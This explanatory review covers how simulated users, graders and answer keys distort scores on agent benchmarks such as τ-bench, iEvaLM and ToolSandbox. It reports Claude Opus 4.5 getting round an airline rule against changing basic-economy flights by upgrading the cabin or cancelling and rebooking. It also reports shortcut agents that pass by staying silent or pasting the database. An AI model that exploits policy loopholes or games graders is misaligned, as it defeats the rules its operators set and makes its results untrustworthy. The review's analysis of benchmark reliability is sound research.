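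The calculation also assumes that the simulated user makes as many mistakes with a perfect agent as it did with GPT-4.1. In telecom this is clearly false, because the one error annotators found there occurs only after the agent offers a transfer. GPT-4.1 failed about two-thirds of the telecom tasks and must often have given up and offered a transfer, which an agent that repairs the phone has no reason to do. This may be why OpenAI's later GPT-5 reached the supposed ceiling with GPT-4.1 still simulating the user. It scored 93.9% on telecom in Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a separate implementation of the benchmark, and 95.8% on the benchmark's own leaderboard.

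The ceiling changes again in *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a later benchmark in the same series, where OpenAI's GPT-5.2 plays the customers of a bank. Two annotators with customer service experience checked 194 conversations and found critical errors in only 4. At that rate, a perfect agent could reach 98% at pass^1 and about 92% at pass^4. The newer model may not account for all of the improvement, because the bank's tasks differ from the airline's, but the 87% and 57% clearly apply only to GPT-4.1 playing airline customers.

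Developers can also raise the highest achievable score by rewriting the customer's prompt. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it added text to the telecom customer's prompt because the customer was ending conversations incorrectly, according to a methods note in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*. This sounds like the fault the annotators had found. Correcting it is reasonable, but scores with the corrected customer aren't strictly comparable with scores from the original. Anthropic also added instructions to the agent's manual for the telecom and airline tasks to address Claude's known mistakes, so the published score reflects those changes too.

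## Errors found in τ-bench, and its later versions

The score can be wrong even when the simulated user follows its instruction perfectly, because the grader, the answer key or the agent's prompt may be faulty. In the second half of 2025, three groups each reported one of these faults in τ-bench's airline tasks.

### An agent that does nothing

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that answers every message with an empty reply. It passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks.

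In the 19 airline tasks that it passed, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that sends blank messages until the conversation ends therefore gets the same reward of 1 as an agent that looks up the ticket, explains the rule and keeps refusing.

The silent agent's 38% on the airline tasks is higher than the score of any of the eight models in the 2024 table. GPT-4o, the best of them, got about 35%. Repeated trials widen the gap. The silent agent's pass^8 is also 38%, because silence has the same effect in every trial and the airline's customers have no tools to change the database themselves.

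Zhu and colleagues found another shortcut in the output check, which searches the agent's messages for required text. In 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the shop tasks, that text appears word for word in the database. An agent that pastes the whole database into the chat passes these tasks too, for a total of 40% of airline tasks and 9.6% of shop tasks.

The paper calls these figures overestimates of performance, but they are the most an agent could gain from the shortcuts, and a real agent may gain much less. An agent that tries to please every customer fails the 19 refusal tasks, and GPT-4o without the policy in its prompt did far worse than the silent agent. However, the tasks don't check whether the agent found the relevant rule and told the customer about it.

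Yao and colleagues searched for shop tasks that agents seldom solved. This could not have caught the fault, because a task that any agent can pass by staying silent looks easy. Zhu and colleagues recommend looking for surprising successes as well as surprising failures, and reporting simple baselines next to the models' scores. A silent agent would be an easy baseline to run on any benchmark that checks the final state. It would score zero on τ²-bench's telecom repairs, because the phone would stay broken.

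### Test tasks among the worked examples

Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard runs many models through the same benchmarks and publishes the cost of each run. According to the changelog on its *TAU-bench Airline* page, the leaderboard withdrew all results for one agent on December 8, 2025. The agent was "few-shot", meaning that its prompt included worked examples of how to handle customers, and the file of examples contained tasks from the test.

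The help was in the agent's prompt before the conversation began, so a better simulated user would not have prevented the problem. A transcript could show a faultless customer and an agent that asked all the right questions, and only someone who compared the prompt with the test set could have found the problem. When a simulated user leaks an answer, by contrast, a reader can find the leak in the transcript, and every agent that talks to that user may benefit. The remedy was also different, since Princeton could remove one agent and keep the tasks.

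Two other agents remain on the leaderboard, and their scores show how much results depend on the software around the model. One was written for τ-bench and calls the benchmark's tools directly. The other, which *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) calls the HAL Generalist Agent, was tested with 14 models or model settings on the same 50 tasks.

| Model | τ-bench's own agent | Generalist agent |
|---|---|---|
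| o4-mini, high effort | 56% | 18% |
| o3, medium effort | 54% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 54% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 48% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 44% | 18% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36% | 10% |

Each figure comes from a single run, so chance could easily move it by ten points, but chance cannot account for the 38 points that o4-mini lost. Most of the generalist agent's scores in this table are below the 38% that an agent gets for doing nothing, which suggests that it often took actions it should have refused.

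### A permitted way around the rule

In a case that Anthropic reported in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 helped a customer in a way the designers had not foreseen. The customer has a basic economy ticket and wants to fly two days later. The airline's policy forbids agents to change basic economy flights, and the answer key requires a refusal. But the policy also lets any customer, including one in basic economy, change cabin. Claude upgraded the customer to a higher cabin first and then changed the flights, which the policy allows for every other kind of ticket. The attempt failed because the final database did not match the required one.

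Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, describes this solution as "insightful (and legitimate)" and says the benchmark's designers had not anticipated it. But the technical report published with the model, *System Card* (2025), calls it a loophole and says it conflicted with the policy's apparent intent. The report also describes another approach, in which the model cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a modification. The model's written reasoning included remarks such as "This is heartbreaking" about a customer who had to reschedule after a death in the family.

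Whether the agent should have refused depends on the purpose of the airline's rule. If the aim is to make people pay more for a flexible ticket, a customer who pays for the upgrade has met it. But according to the system card, the model sometimes considered moving the customer back to the cheaper cabin afterwards, which is harder to defend. It is also unclear whether the agent should refuse to cancel and rebook, since at least one τ-bench task requires it to propose that.

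Anthropic then rewrote the policy to explicitly forbid every way of ending up with a changed flight, and the model stopped using the loopholes, so the original failures were at least partly due to the policy's wording. Yao and colleagues had tuned the tasks to allow only one acceptable outcome each, but a stronger agent found another that they had missed. Anthropic advised against using the airline tasks to compare models or to measure how well they follow a policy.

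### Correcting the tasks

Anthropic also made its own corrected version of the airline tasks, which repaired the loopholes and several other faults in the instructions and grading, and sent the changes to the benchmark's maintainers. It then scored three of its models on both versions:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | +17.7 |
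| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% | +7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% | +14.9 |

The corrections raised every score and also changed the gaps between models. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were level on the original tasks but 10 points apart, or about five tasks, on the corrected ones. Opus 4.1 went from 7 points behind Sonnet 4.5 to half a point ahead. The original scores would therefore have misled someone choosing between either pair.

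Princeton also found faults, which matters because a developer that corrects a test its own models are failing has an obvious interest in the outcome. Princeton's page *τ-bench (airline, clean)* covers only the 26 tasks without known issues and lists what was wrong with the rest. Some answer keys contained wrong passenger details or values of the wrong type. Others contradicted the policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a flight that the policy says it must not cancel. Some customers asked for things to be done on dates that had already passed.

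The best agent averaged 83.1% on the 26 sound tasks, while the best average that Princeton lists for all 50 is 58.8%. If the two tables cover the same agents, the one that scored 83.1% passed at most about a third of the faulty tasks. Some of those tasks may be harder even without the errors, so the errors may not explain the whole 24-point gap. Anthropic's comparison is better in this respect because Anthropic repaired the faulty tasks instead of dropping them.

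In March 2026, Sierra released τ³-bench, which includes more than 75 corrections to existing tasks. Many came from an outside audit by Amazon called τ²-Bench Verified, and several from Anthropic. The project's README, the introductory page for its code, names four kinds of repair:

- removing actions that the answer key wrongly required
- clarifying ambiguous instructions
- changing conditions that no agent could have met
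- telling the customer what to do when a first choice is unavailable

The last of these keeps the simulated user from having to improvise when, say, a flight is sold out. Sierra's announcement of the release lists corrections to the airline, shop and telecom tasks, but the README lists banking instead of telecom.

The scores in Anthropic's table are the best available guide to the size of the effect, although its corrections may differ from those in τ³-bench. They suggest that an airline score from before March 2026 may be 7 to 18 points too low for a strong model, and that the error varies by model. Old and new scores are therefore not comparable, even under the same benchmark name.

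### τ-Knowledge: a bank with 698 documents

In the shop and airline tasks, the agent's prompt contains the whole policy. *τ-Knowledge*, one of two extensions in τ³-bench, simulates a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents totaling about 195,000 tokens (word fragments). The documents cover accounts, cards, fees and internal procedures. On average, a task requires information from 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls, and the longest takes 33.

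The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 are mentioned only in the documents, so the agent cannot use one until it finds the right page. In one task, a customer has lost a wallet and asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but the card's policy and recent transactions mean the agent must cancel it instead. An agent that freezes the card without reading further leaves the database in the wrong final state.

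The simulated user is also more tightly controlled than in τ-bench. Each of the 97 tasks includes conditional rules for the customer. For example, if the agent asks about shipping, the customer requests the express service. If the agent freezes all three debit cards, the customer reports that one has turned up in a jacket pocket. Unlike a line in a fixed script, this report comes only after the agent has frozen the cards, so the agent has to undo part of its own work. A language model writes whatever the rules do not cover.

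To make the answer keys easier to check, the designers first had language models generate a structured table of the bank's products and their properties, such as interest rates and fees, and then had models turn the table into ordinary articles. If a task depends on only one savings account having certain features, a program can confirm that in the table. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks then checked each one and worked through at least one correct solution by hand. After running the models, the team read the conversations again to look for loopholes and shortcuts. Such a review might well have found the 19 tasks that an agent could pass by staying silent.

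At release, the best result in *τ-Knowledge* was 25.5%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and no configuration exceeded 13.4% on pass^4. To see how much of the difficulty lay in searching, the researchers also tested agents that were given the necessary documents at the start. The best score was then 39.7%, from Claude Opus 4.5. The two scores come from different models, so the 14-point difference doesn't exactly measure the effect of searching. The best model's failure on 60% of tasks, even with every necessary document, is more informative. These agents had trouble applying rules that interact with each other and with the customer's account.

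Models with similar scores also differed greatly in speed. GPT-5.2, searching the documents with typed commands, scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 but took roughly nine times as long. A check of the final state doesn't measure how long a customer would have to wait.

By May 2026, when Sierra published an update to *τ-Knowledge*, GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4%, with a pass^4 of 20.6%. It searched about 9 times per task, compared with 19 for GPT-5.2, because its queries were more precise. According to the update, the stronger models search again when the customer brings up something new, while the weakest search once at the beginning and rely on what they found. Many models also fail by doing too much, for example by correctly replacing a customer's card and then filing a fraud dispute that nobody asked for. The strict database comparison that let a silent agent pass some airline tasks, where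 no change was required, correctly fails an agent here for making an extra change.

### τ-Voice: a caller on a bad line

The other extension turns the existing tasks into telephone calls. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that listen and speak at the same time, so that the caller can interrupt them. It uses the same 278 tasks, tools, policies and grader as the written versions for the shop, the airline and telecom, so a difference between a written and a spoken score cannot come from the tasks.

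The simulated caller is still a language model that writes text. Sierra's *τ-voice*, a post about the benchmark, describes what happens to that text before the agent hears it:

1. GPT-4.1 writes the caller's next line.
2. A speech program reads it aloud in one of several voices with different accents.
3. The simulator mixes in street noise, coughs or other vocal tics, and remarks that the caller makes to someone else.
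4. It compresses the sound to telephone quality, muffles it at times and drops short pieces of it.

Every two seconds, a language model is prompted separately to decide whether the caller interrupts, gives way or says something like "uh-huh". The simulation exchanges sound in 0.2-second pieces and does not have to run in real time. If the model playing the caller takes several seconds to respond, the simulation pauses and the agent hears no gap. The designers could therefore use a capable model as the caller instead of a fast one.

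The simulated caller reads a transcript of what the agent says, so unlike a person, it never mishears anything. The researchers checked 91 calls and found the agent's speech intelligible in all of them, which justifies using a transcript as far as the agent's pronunciation goes, but a real caller on a noisy street would still miss words. The accents come from a speech program rather than recordings of people, and all the calls are in English.

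When *τ-Voice* appeared, voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31 to 51% of the tasks with clean sound and orderly turns, and 26 to 38% with noise, accents and interruptions. GPT-5 completed 85% in writing. The paper's summary for general readers probably overstates how much of this gap is due to voice, because GPT-5 reasons at length before it acts and most of the voice agents did not. GPT-4.1, which also does not reason this way, completed 54% in writing, only 3 points more than the best voice agent with clean sound. Noise, accents and interruptions lowered the top voice score by another 13 points.

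A later result also suggests that reasoning improves scores. The best score was 30% in August 2025. In April 2026, xAI released a voice model that reasons before it speaks, and the best score rose from 38% to 67% in about two months.

Many failures begin when the agent checks who is calling. The caller spells out a name or an email address, the agent mishears one letter, and the account lookup fails. The policy forbids any change before the agent has identified the customer, so the agent can't complete the task. In other calls, noise covers the caller's "yes" and the agent keeps asking for confirmation. Two annotators looked for the first serious error in failed calls where an agent had passed the same task in text or with clean audio. They attributed 79 to 90% of these failures to the agent and the rest to other causes.

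### Scores in late 2026

The three older domains now do little to separate the leading models in text conversations. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of telecom tasks in 2025. *Tau2 Telecom*, a page on the benchmark-tracking website LLM Stats, lists Claude Opus 4.6 and Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Thinking at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. The site's *Tau2 Retail* page gives Claude Opus 4.6 the highest retail score, 91.9%. Newer models have since replaced these, and they have almost no room to improve on telecom. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench*, a page in a Stanford database of test results, marks the whole benchmark as saturated, meaning that the best scores are too close to the maximum to tell good models apart.

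The airline results are less settled, partly because people still run different versions of the test. On November 20, 2026, OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to the companies that host models, listed GPT-5.1 first with 80.0% on its page *τ²-Bench: Airline*. Opus 4.5 had reached 87.8% a year earlier, but on Anthropic's corrected tasks, with a different simulated user and extra instructions in the agent's prompt. OpenRouter runs the same model at several hosting companies to find any that serve it badly, rather than to find the most capable model.

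| Domain | Highest score | Model | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 99.3% | Claude Opus 4.6, LongCat-Flash-Thinking | LLM Stats |
| Shop | 91.9% | Claude Opus 4.6 | LLM Stats |
| Airline, corrected by Anthropic | 87.8% | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
| Airline, as run by OpenRouter | 80.0% | GPT-5.1 | OpenRouter, November 2026 |
| Voice, three domains together | 67% | Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | Sierra, April 2026 |
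| Banking | 51.3% | Qwen3.8 Max | Artificial Analysis, December 2026 |

Banking has the most room for improvement. *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. The best score has doubled since March. The top three models differ by less than one of the 97 tasks, so the benchmark can distinguish this year's models from last year's but can't rank the top three. Voice scores also have room to improve, and their 29-point jump in spring 2026 suggests that the 67% figure may already be out of date.

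In September 2026, members of the same group published *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a harder test in which an AI system has to build the customer-service agent. The system gets a company's records, an existing codebase, a spending limit and a client who holds some of the requirements. The researchers then test the agent it built on simulated customers that it has not seen. Across 53 tasks, the best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, produced agents that passed 23.9% of the conversations. The systems asked their clients almost nothing and usually delivered the first design that ran.

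## iEvaLM: a simulated film viewer who names the film

*Rethinking the Evaluation for Conversational Recommendation* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2023) introduced iEvaLM, a test of agents that recommend films in conversation. The simulated user gets the title of the correct film and an instruction never to say it, whereas the customers in τ-bench can't give away the required result because they don't have it. *How Reliable is Your Simulator?* (Zhu, Huang and Sang, 2024) showed that the simulated user sometimes said the title anyway, and that these leaks accounted for much of some agents' scores.

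### Why the viewer knows the title

Wang and colleagues started from two collections of recorded chats: ReDial, in which one crowdworker recommends films to another, and OpenDialKG, which also covers books, sports and music. In the usual test, the chat stopped just before a recommendation, and the agent had to name the film that came next in the recording. ChatGPT did badly at this. When a user asked for films for a night with friends, it suggested The Hangover, Bridesmaids and eight others, and scored zero because the recorded answer was Black Panther. Two annotators read 100 of its failures and found that in 36 of them ChatGPT had asked a clarifying question, which got no reply because the chat was prerecorded.

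In iEvaLM, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 plays the user and continues the recorded chat for up to five rounds. Its instruction includes the title of the target film. The model must accept that film, refuse any other, and answer questions with information about the target. The instruction has two separate bans on giving the title, one for refusals and one for answers. Including the title is convenient because the model can match recommendations against it and describe the film from its training data.

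The score is Recall@k, the share of target films that appear among the agent's first k recommendations:

Recall@k = target films among the first k recommendations / all target films

Bernard and Balog (2025) note in *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* that more than 80% of the cases in ReDial have a single target. In those cases, Recall@k is 1 if the target film is on the agent's list of k films and 0 if it isn't, so the average is a success rate. Recall@1 counts only the agent's first choice, while Recall@50 allows 49 wrong films alongside the right one.

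In free conversation with the simulated user, ChatGPT's Recall@10 on ReDial rose from 0.174 to 0.440. It reached 0.536 in a second version of the test, where the agent could only recommend films or ask about genre, actor or director, and the user answered from templates. The templates can't name the film, so this version is also an unplanned check on leaks, and it shows that ChatGPT could improve without free conversation. UniCRS, an older system trained on recorded chats, apparently could not, since its Recall@1 was 0.050 on the recordings, 0.053 with templates and 0.107 in free conversation. This would be expected if UniCRS gained mainly from being given the title, although a system trained on natural chat may also perform badly with templates.

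Wang and colleagues checked the simulated user against people by having five annotators play the user in 100 ReDial examples. The four agents ranked in the same order with the annotators as with the model, and ChatGPT's Recall@10 was 0.56 with the annotators and 0.46 with the model. The annotators had the same instruction as the model, including the film's title, so the check shows that a model can replace a person who already knows the answer, but few people looking for a film already know which one they want.

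### Two ways for the title to get out

Zhu, Huang and Sang reran iEvaLM on ReDial and the film part of OpenDialKG, with up to five turns per conversation. They used the same four agents: ChatGPT and three systems trained on recorded chats (UniCRS, KBRD and BARCOR). They found that the agent could get the film's title in two ways.

In a history leak, the recorded chat that opens the conversation already mentions the target film, so the agent only has to repeat it. ChatGPT's prompt in iEvaLM even allows it to recommend films already mentioned in the dialogue. The simulated user doesn't cause this leak, and the older test on fixed recordings had the same fault. In a reply leak, the simulated user gives the film's title despite being instructed not to. Only the reply leak is an answer leak in the sense used so far.

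Zhu, Huang and Sang then recalculated the scores without the conversations in which a leak had led to a success. For Recall@1 on ReDial, they report:

| Agent | All conversations | Without history leaks | Without reply leaks | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBRD | 0.033 | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| BARCOR | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| UniCRS | 0.219 | 0.204 | 0.081 | 0.029 |
| ChatGPT | 0.220 | 0.198 | 0.149 | 0.044 |

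UniCRS lost 87% of its score and ChatGPT 80%. (UniCRS's 0.219 is twice what Wang and colleagues had measured in free conversation, a difference that the audit doesn't explain.)

For these two agents, the larger source of leaks was the simulated user's replies on ReDial and the recorded conversation history on OpenDialKG. Removing history leaks on OpenDialKG lowered ChatGPT's Recall@1 from 0.425 to 0.243, while removing reply leaks raised it slightly to 0.432.

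The leaks also changed the agents' ranking. In Recall@10 on ReDial, KBRD beat BARCOR by 0.229 to 0.190 with the leaks, but fell to last of the four agents without them, scoring 0.143 to BARCOR's 0.187. The reversal depends on the length of the list, because in Recall@50 KBRD stayed ahead of BARCOR without the leaks, by 0.451 to 0.430.

Zhu, Huang and Sang conclude that UniCRS remains the best of the three trained systems, which holds for the longer lists but not for the first recommendation. On OpenDialKG, UniCRS led BARCOR in Recall@1 by 0.280 to 0.273 with leaks but trailed it by 0.167 to 0.198 without them. It also trailed BARCOR on ReDial without leaks, though by only 0.003.

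They also noted the turn in which each success came. For every agent, a very high share came in the first turn, before the simulated user had said anything. Those successes show only that the agent could use a recorded conversation, although iEvaLM was meant to test how well agents converse.

### Successes that needed no leak

Removing every leaked success underestimates the agent, because it might have found some of those films anyway. Suppose an agent can find the film unaided in 20 of 100 conversations, and the simulated user names it in 50, including 10 of those 20. If the agent always uses the title when it hears it, it succeeds in 60 conversations. Removing the 50 leaked successes leaves 10 out of 100, a success rate of 10%, although the agent can find the film unaided in 20% of conversations.

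Dropping the 50 conversations from the total as well would give 10 out of 50, the correct 20%, but this method works only if leaks occur at random. Reply leaks don't, because an agent that finds the film in the first turn ends the conversation before the user can leak anything. Conversations with leaks therefore tend to be harder, and dropping them makes the score too high.

It's unclear which of these calculations the audit used, and its figures fit neither. In the table above, removing history leaks lowers ChatGPT's score by 0.022, and removing reply leaks lowers it by 0.071. Removing both should lower it by at most about 0.10, whether or not the total shrinks, but the reported drop is 0.176. Some scores also rise, such as ChatGPT's Recall@50 on ReDial, which goes from 0.816 to 0.833 without history leaks. That can't happen if only successes are removed. The recalculation must have removed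 other conversations or changed something else, so ChatGPT's 0.044 is weak evidence of what it could do without leaks.

### SimpleUserSim: the attributes without the title

A better test is to run the conversations again with a user who doesn't know the title. Zhu, Huang and Sang did this with SimpleUserSim, a simulated user that has only the film's attributes until the agent recommends the film. It also uses a different prompt depending on whether the agent has just chatted, asked a question or made a recommendation. These are the Recall@1 scores on ReDial for both simulated users:

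| Agent | iEvaLM, all | SimpleUserSim, all | iEvaLM, leaks removed | SimpleUserSim, leaks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBRD | 0.033 | 0.027 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| BARCOR | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.030 |
| UniCRS | 0.219 | 0.073 | 0.029 | 0.030 |
| ChatGPT | 0.220 | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.169 |

UniCRS and ChatGPT scored about the same when the simulated user was given the film's title, but ChatGPT scored almost three times as high when the user wasn't. The leaked titles had hidden a large difference between the two agents, because ChatGPT could work out the film from a description while UniCRS mostly needed the title.

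The two right-hand columns agree closely for the three trained systems but differ by a factor of nearly four for ChatGPT. The simplest explanation is that ChatGPT could have succeeded without many of the leaks, so removing its leaked successes also removed evidence of real ability. But the simulated users differ both in whether they know the title and in when they express their preferences. SimpleUserSim expresses them even when the agent is only making small talk, and these extra hints may have helped ChatGPT. Removing the title from the old prompt and changing nothing else would have separated the two effects.

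Reply leaks fell sharply on ReDial with SimpleUserSim. Removing them lowered Recall@1 by 4% for UniCRS and 5% for ChatGPT, compared with 63% and 32% under iEvaLM. Recall@50 fell by 0.3% or less for all four agents, compared with 7% to 18% under iEvaLM. OpenDialKG, where replies had leaked little to begin with, showed no such improvement. Removing reply leaks there lowered ChatGPT's Recall@1 by 9% with SimpleUserSim, but raised it slightly with iEvaLM.

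Some leaks remain because the model playing the user can name many films. When asked about its taste, it may list a favourite director's best work and include the target, even though it hasn't been told which film that is. Leaks from the conversation history also remain because they are in the recorded conversations. Removing them still cuts KBRD's score with SimpleUserSim by two-thirds, from 0.027 to 0.009.

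Designers still give the simulated user a target and ask it not to reveal it. *Re2A* (2026), a recommendation system that also uses a visual scene, is tested with a simulated user that has a hidden target item and an instruction to keep it private. Nair, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems*, list leakage as one of three main problems with current simulated users. They are concerned that the simulated user names films from its viewing history in its replies. They replace the titles with a summary, so that The Godfather, Goodfellas and Casino become a preference for character-driven crime dramas with moral ambiguity.

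### PEPPER: a viewer with no film in mind

A user can give a film away without naming it, for example by describing *Titanic* as "a romance on an ocean liner that hits an iceberg". In *Stop Playing the Guessing Game!*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025) object to any simulated user whose answers all describe one particular film, even if the user knows only the film's attributes. The agent can collect clues until it guesses the film, without having to learn what the user likes in general.

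To show this, Kim and colleagues divided the films that a viewer liked into two groups and described only one group to the simulated user. Agents were much better at finding the films in that group than those in the other. An agent that understood the viewer's taste should have done reasonably well on both.

Kim and colleagues' own test, PEPPER, gives the simulated user no target. The user starts with general preferences drawn from a real viewer's history and reviews. During the conversation, it also forms "reflected preferences" by considering what it likes or dislikes about the films the agent has recommended. For example, a user who first wanted a serious drama might see a heist film among the recommendations, realise that a clever plot appeals more, and say so in the next message.

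The simulated user then has no title to leak and no single film to hint at in its answers. An agent can also get credit for showing the user varied films, which in iEvaLM would only have led to a refusal and another clue. PEPPER can't prevent history leaks in other tests, but it doesn't need a recorded chat about the target to set up the user.

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, found some evidence that people form preferences as they go. They asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater, then asked each of them ten questions about features such as price, neckline and material. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. After seeing examples, they could state a preference in 85% of cases. The study was small and limited to clothes, and offering help as an option may have encouraged people to take it. Still, a simulated user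 who can answer every question immediately is clearly unlike these shoppers.

### Who decides that a film was right?

PEPPER removes the target from the user's instruction but not from the grader. Kim and colleagues hold back some of the films that the real viewer liked and count how many of them the agent recommends over the whole conversation:

Preference Coverage at turn t = held-back films recommended in turns 1 to t / all held-back films

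They average this over the users. Unlike Recall@k for a single turn, this measure counts a film that the agent recommended earlier and doesn't count it again if the agent repeats it. The two measures can rank the same agents differently.

The user's taste can change, but the list of held-back films is fixed. If the user discovers an interest in heist films and the list has none, an agent that follows the new interest scores nothing for it. The user in PEPPER is supposed to change, whereas the τ-bench customer's choice of the wrong lamp was a mistake by the simulated user. An agent can also raise its Preference Coverage by recommending many different films without learning anything about the user, so that score has to be paired with a measure of how well the agent elicits the user's preferences.

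One alternative is to let the simulated user accept any film that has the qualities it is looking for. In *Interplay* (Ramos, Xia and colleagues, 2026), these qualities come from a review of one film, which might describe a mind-bending thriller with a complex plot. The score then depends partly on the user's judgment, which can be poor. When Ramos and colleagues replayed recorded conversations with Llama 3.1 70B as the user, it rejected every film in 64% of them, including the film whose review had supplied the qualities. A much smaller model that they had trained for the role did so in only 2%.

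Other simulated users err in the opposite direction. Nair and colleagues report that these users tend to accept most recommendations, while real users reject nearly half. An overly agreeable user would make an agent look better than it is, even if the agent had asked very little. Ramos and colleagues also score each recommended film by its similarity to the original, which gives partial credit for a near miss. But films of a similar genre can still be very different in the one quality the user cares about.

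A simulated user without a target also has to invent more. In *SimInter*, Shahabi, Roshandel and colleagues (2026) build such a user by having one language model interview another that plays a ReDial crowdworker, then adding what it reveals to the user's profile. In one interview, the simulated crowdworker claimed to have enjoyed Blue Streak, although the real person's chat indicated that they hadn't seen it. A third model checks the answers against the record and flags such fabrications so that they don't enter the profile. Shahabi and colleagues study how these simulated users behave, but don't score the accuracy of the agents' recommendations.

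Saracay and colleagues keep an exact answer in their benchmark, CoShop, but hide most of it from the simulated user. Each shopper has a target item, which may be a piece of clothing, a film or a book. A program tracks which of the item's features the shopper has formed an opinion about, and the model that writes the shopper's messages receives only those features. A film viewer may know the genre from the start, but usually forms a view on whether the film should build tension slowly only after the agent has shown an example. At the end, the shopper picks one of five recommendations based on what it has learned, and the agent succeeds if the choice is the target.

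Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when given every preference in advance, but only 27.6% of the time after up to five turns with the shopper. Part of that drop may come from the grading setup, in which another model identifies the features each of the agent's messages refers to. In a check by Saracay and colleagues, that model interpreted the agent's questions correctly only 74% of the time, so an agent can ask a good question and get no helpful answer.

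## Limiting what the simulated user knows and says: ToolSandbox and later designs

A simulated user may make up answers to the agent's questions if it knows too little, or give the solution away if it knows too much. Most designers deal with this by choosing what to put in the user instruction, adding rules about what the user may say, or checking each reply before the agent sees it. CoShop uses a more complex method, in which a program tracks what the shopper knows at each turn.

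### A reminder the user must not quote

*ToolSandbox*, by Lu, Holleis and colleagues at Apple (2024), tested phone assistants on 1,032 scenarios. It gave the agent tools for contacts, messages, reminders and phone settings, and OpenAI's GPT-4o played the phone's owner.

In one scenario, the simulated user's goal is to move the next reminder to five o'clock tomorrow. At first, its instructions contained only this goal. When the agent asked for more detail, the simulated user made up that the reminder was about a doctor's appointment. In another conversation, it started acting as the assistant instead of the user.

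Lu and colleagues made three additions:

- a knowledge boundary, which states what the user knows and does not know
- a demonstration, which is a sample conversation that the simulated user can see and the agent cannot
- a tool for ending the conversation, the only tool the user has

The boundary contains the reminder's exact text, "buy a nice rich navy bathing dress", an instruction not to leak it, and a statement that the user knows nothing more. In the demonstration, the user answers a request for details with "I don't have more info", so the agent has to find the reminder on its own. The user ends the conversation when the agent reports success or has failed five times.

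The simulated user gets the text because Lu and colleagues found that a user who knows only the goal often cannot answer follow-up questions or tell whether the agent has finished, and may make things up. With the text, it can recognise the right reminder when the agent reads it out. But it can now also leak the text, and another line in its prompt tells it to answer every question accurately.

### Error rates with each addition

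To measure the effect of the first two additions, the researchers annotated conversations by hand, with GPT-4o as both user and agent:

| What the simulated user had | Fabrications | Failures to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | 12.4% | 6.20% |
| The goal and the knowledge boundary | 7.75% | 3.88% |
| The goal, the boundary and the demonstration | 6.97% | 0.77% |

The boundary reduced fabrication the most, and the demonstration mainly helped the simulated user follow its instructions. Lu and colleagues report that the third addition, the tool, noticeably improved how the user ended conversations, but they give no separate figure for it.

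The sample may be smaller than it looks, because the 1,032 scenarios appear to be 129 different ones in eight versions each. The versions differ only in the agent's tools; for instance, some add irrelevant tools or remove tool descriptions. The percentages in the table match 16, 10 and 9 fabrications and 8, 5 and 1 other failures in 129 conversations. If those are the real counts, the demonstration reduced fabrications only from 10 to 9, which could easily be chance.

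In a second, firmer measurement, the researchers used the complete design and ran all the scenarios four times with each of three agents. The simulated user made an error in 8.0% of conversations with GPT-4o, 7.8% with Claude 3 Opus and 8.1% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Lu and colleagues conclude that these errors should not affect the comparison between agents. The similar rates support that, although the same error could do more damage to an agent that relies more on the user's replies.

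The average also doesn't show which scenarios contain the errors. In 584 scenarios, the first message contains everything the agent needs, so the simulated user has little to invent. Only 224 scenarios start with a request that is vague or incomplete but possible to fulfil. If all of the roughly 71 fabrications per run occurred in those, the rate there would be about 32%. The true rate is probably lower, but fabrication must be a bigger problem in these scenarios than the 7% average suggests.

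### Required and forbidden events

ToolSandbox gives partial credit for events that the designers call milestones. Suppose the user wants to send a message while the phone's cellular service is off. There are four milestones:

1. The agent turns on cellular service.
2. It looks up the right contact, before or after the first step.
3. It calls the messaging tool, after both of these.
4. The database contains a message with the correct phone number and roughly the expected text.

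The grader compares each milestone with each turn of the conversation and scores the match from 0 to 1. It then pairs milestones with turns to get the highest average score while keeping the milestones in the required order. An agent that turns on the service and finds the contact but never sends the message scores (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. Under τ-bench's all-or-nothing rule, it would score 0. A well-worded message to the wrong number scores 0 on the fourth milestone, because the grader takes the geometric mean of the scores for the number and the text, which is 0 if either score is 0.

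A minefield is an event that must not happen. If one occurs, the agent loses all its credit:

score = average over the milestones × (1 if the agent hit no minefield, otherwise 0)

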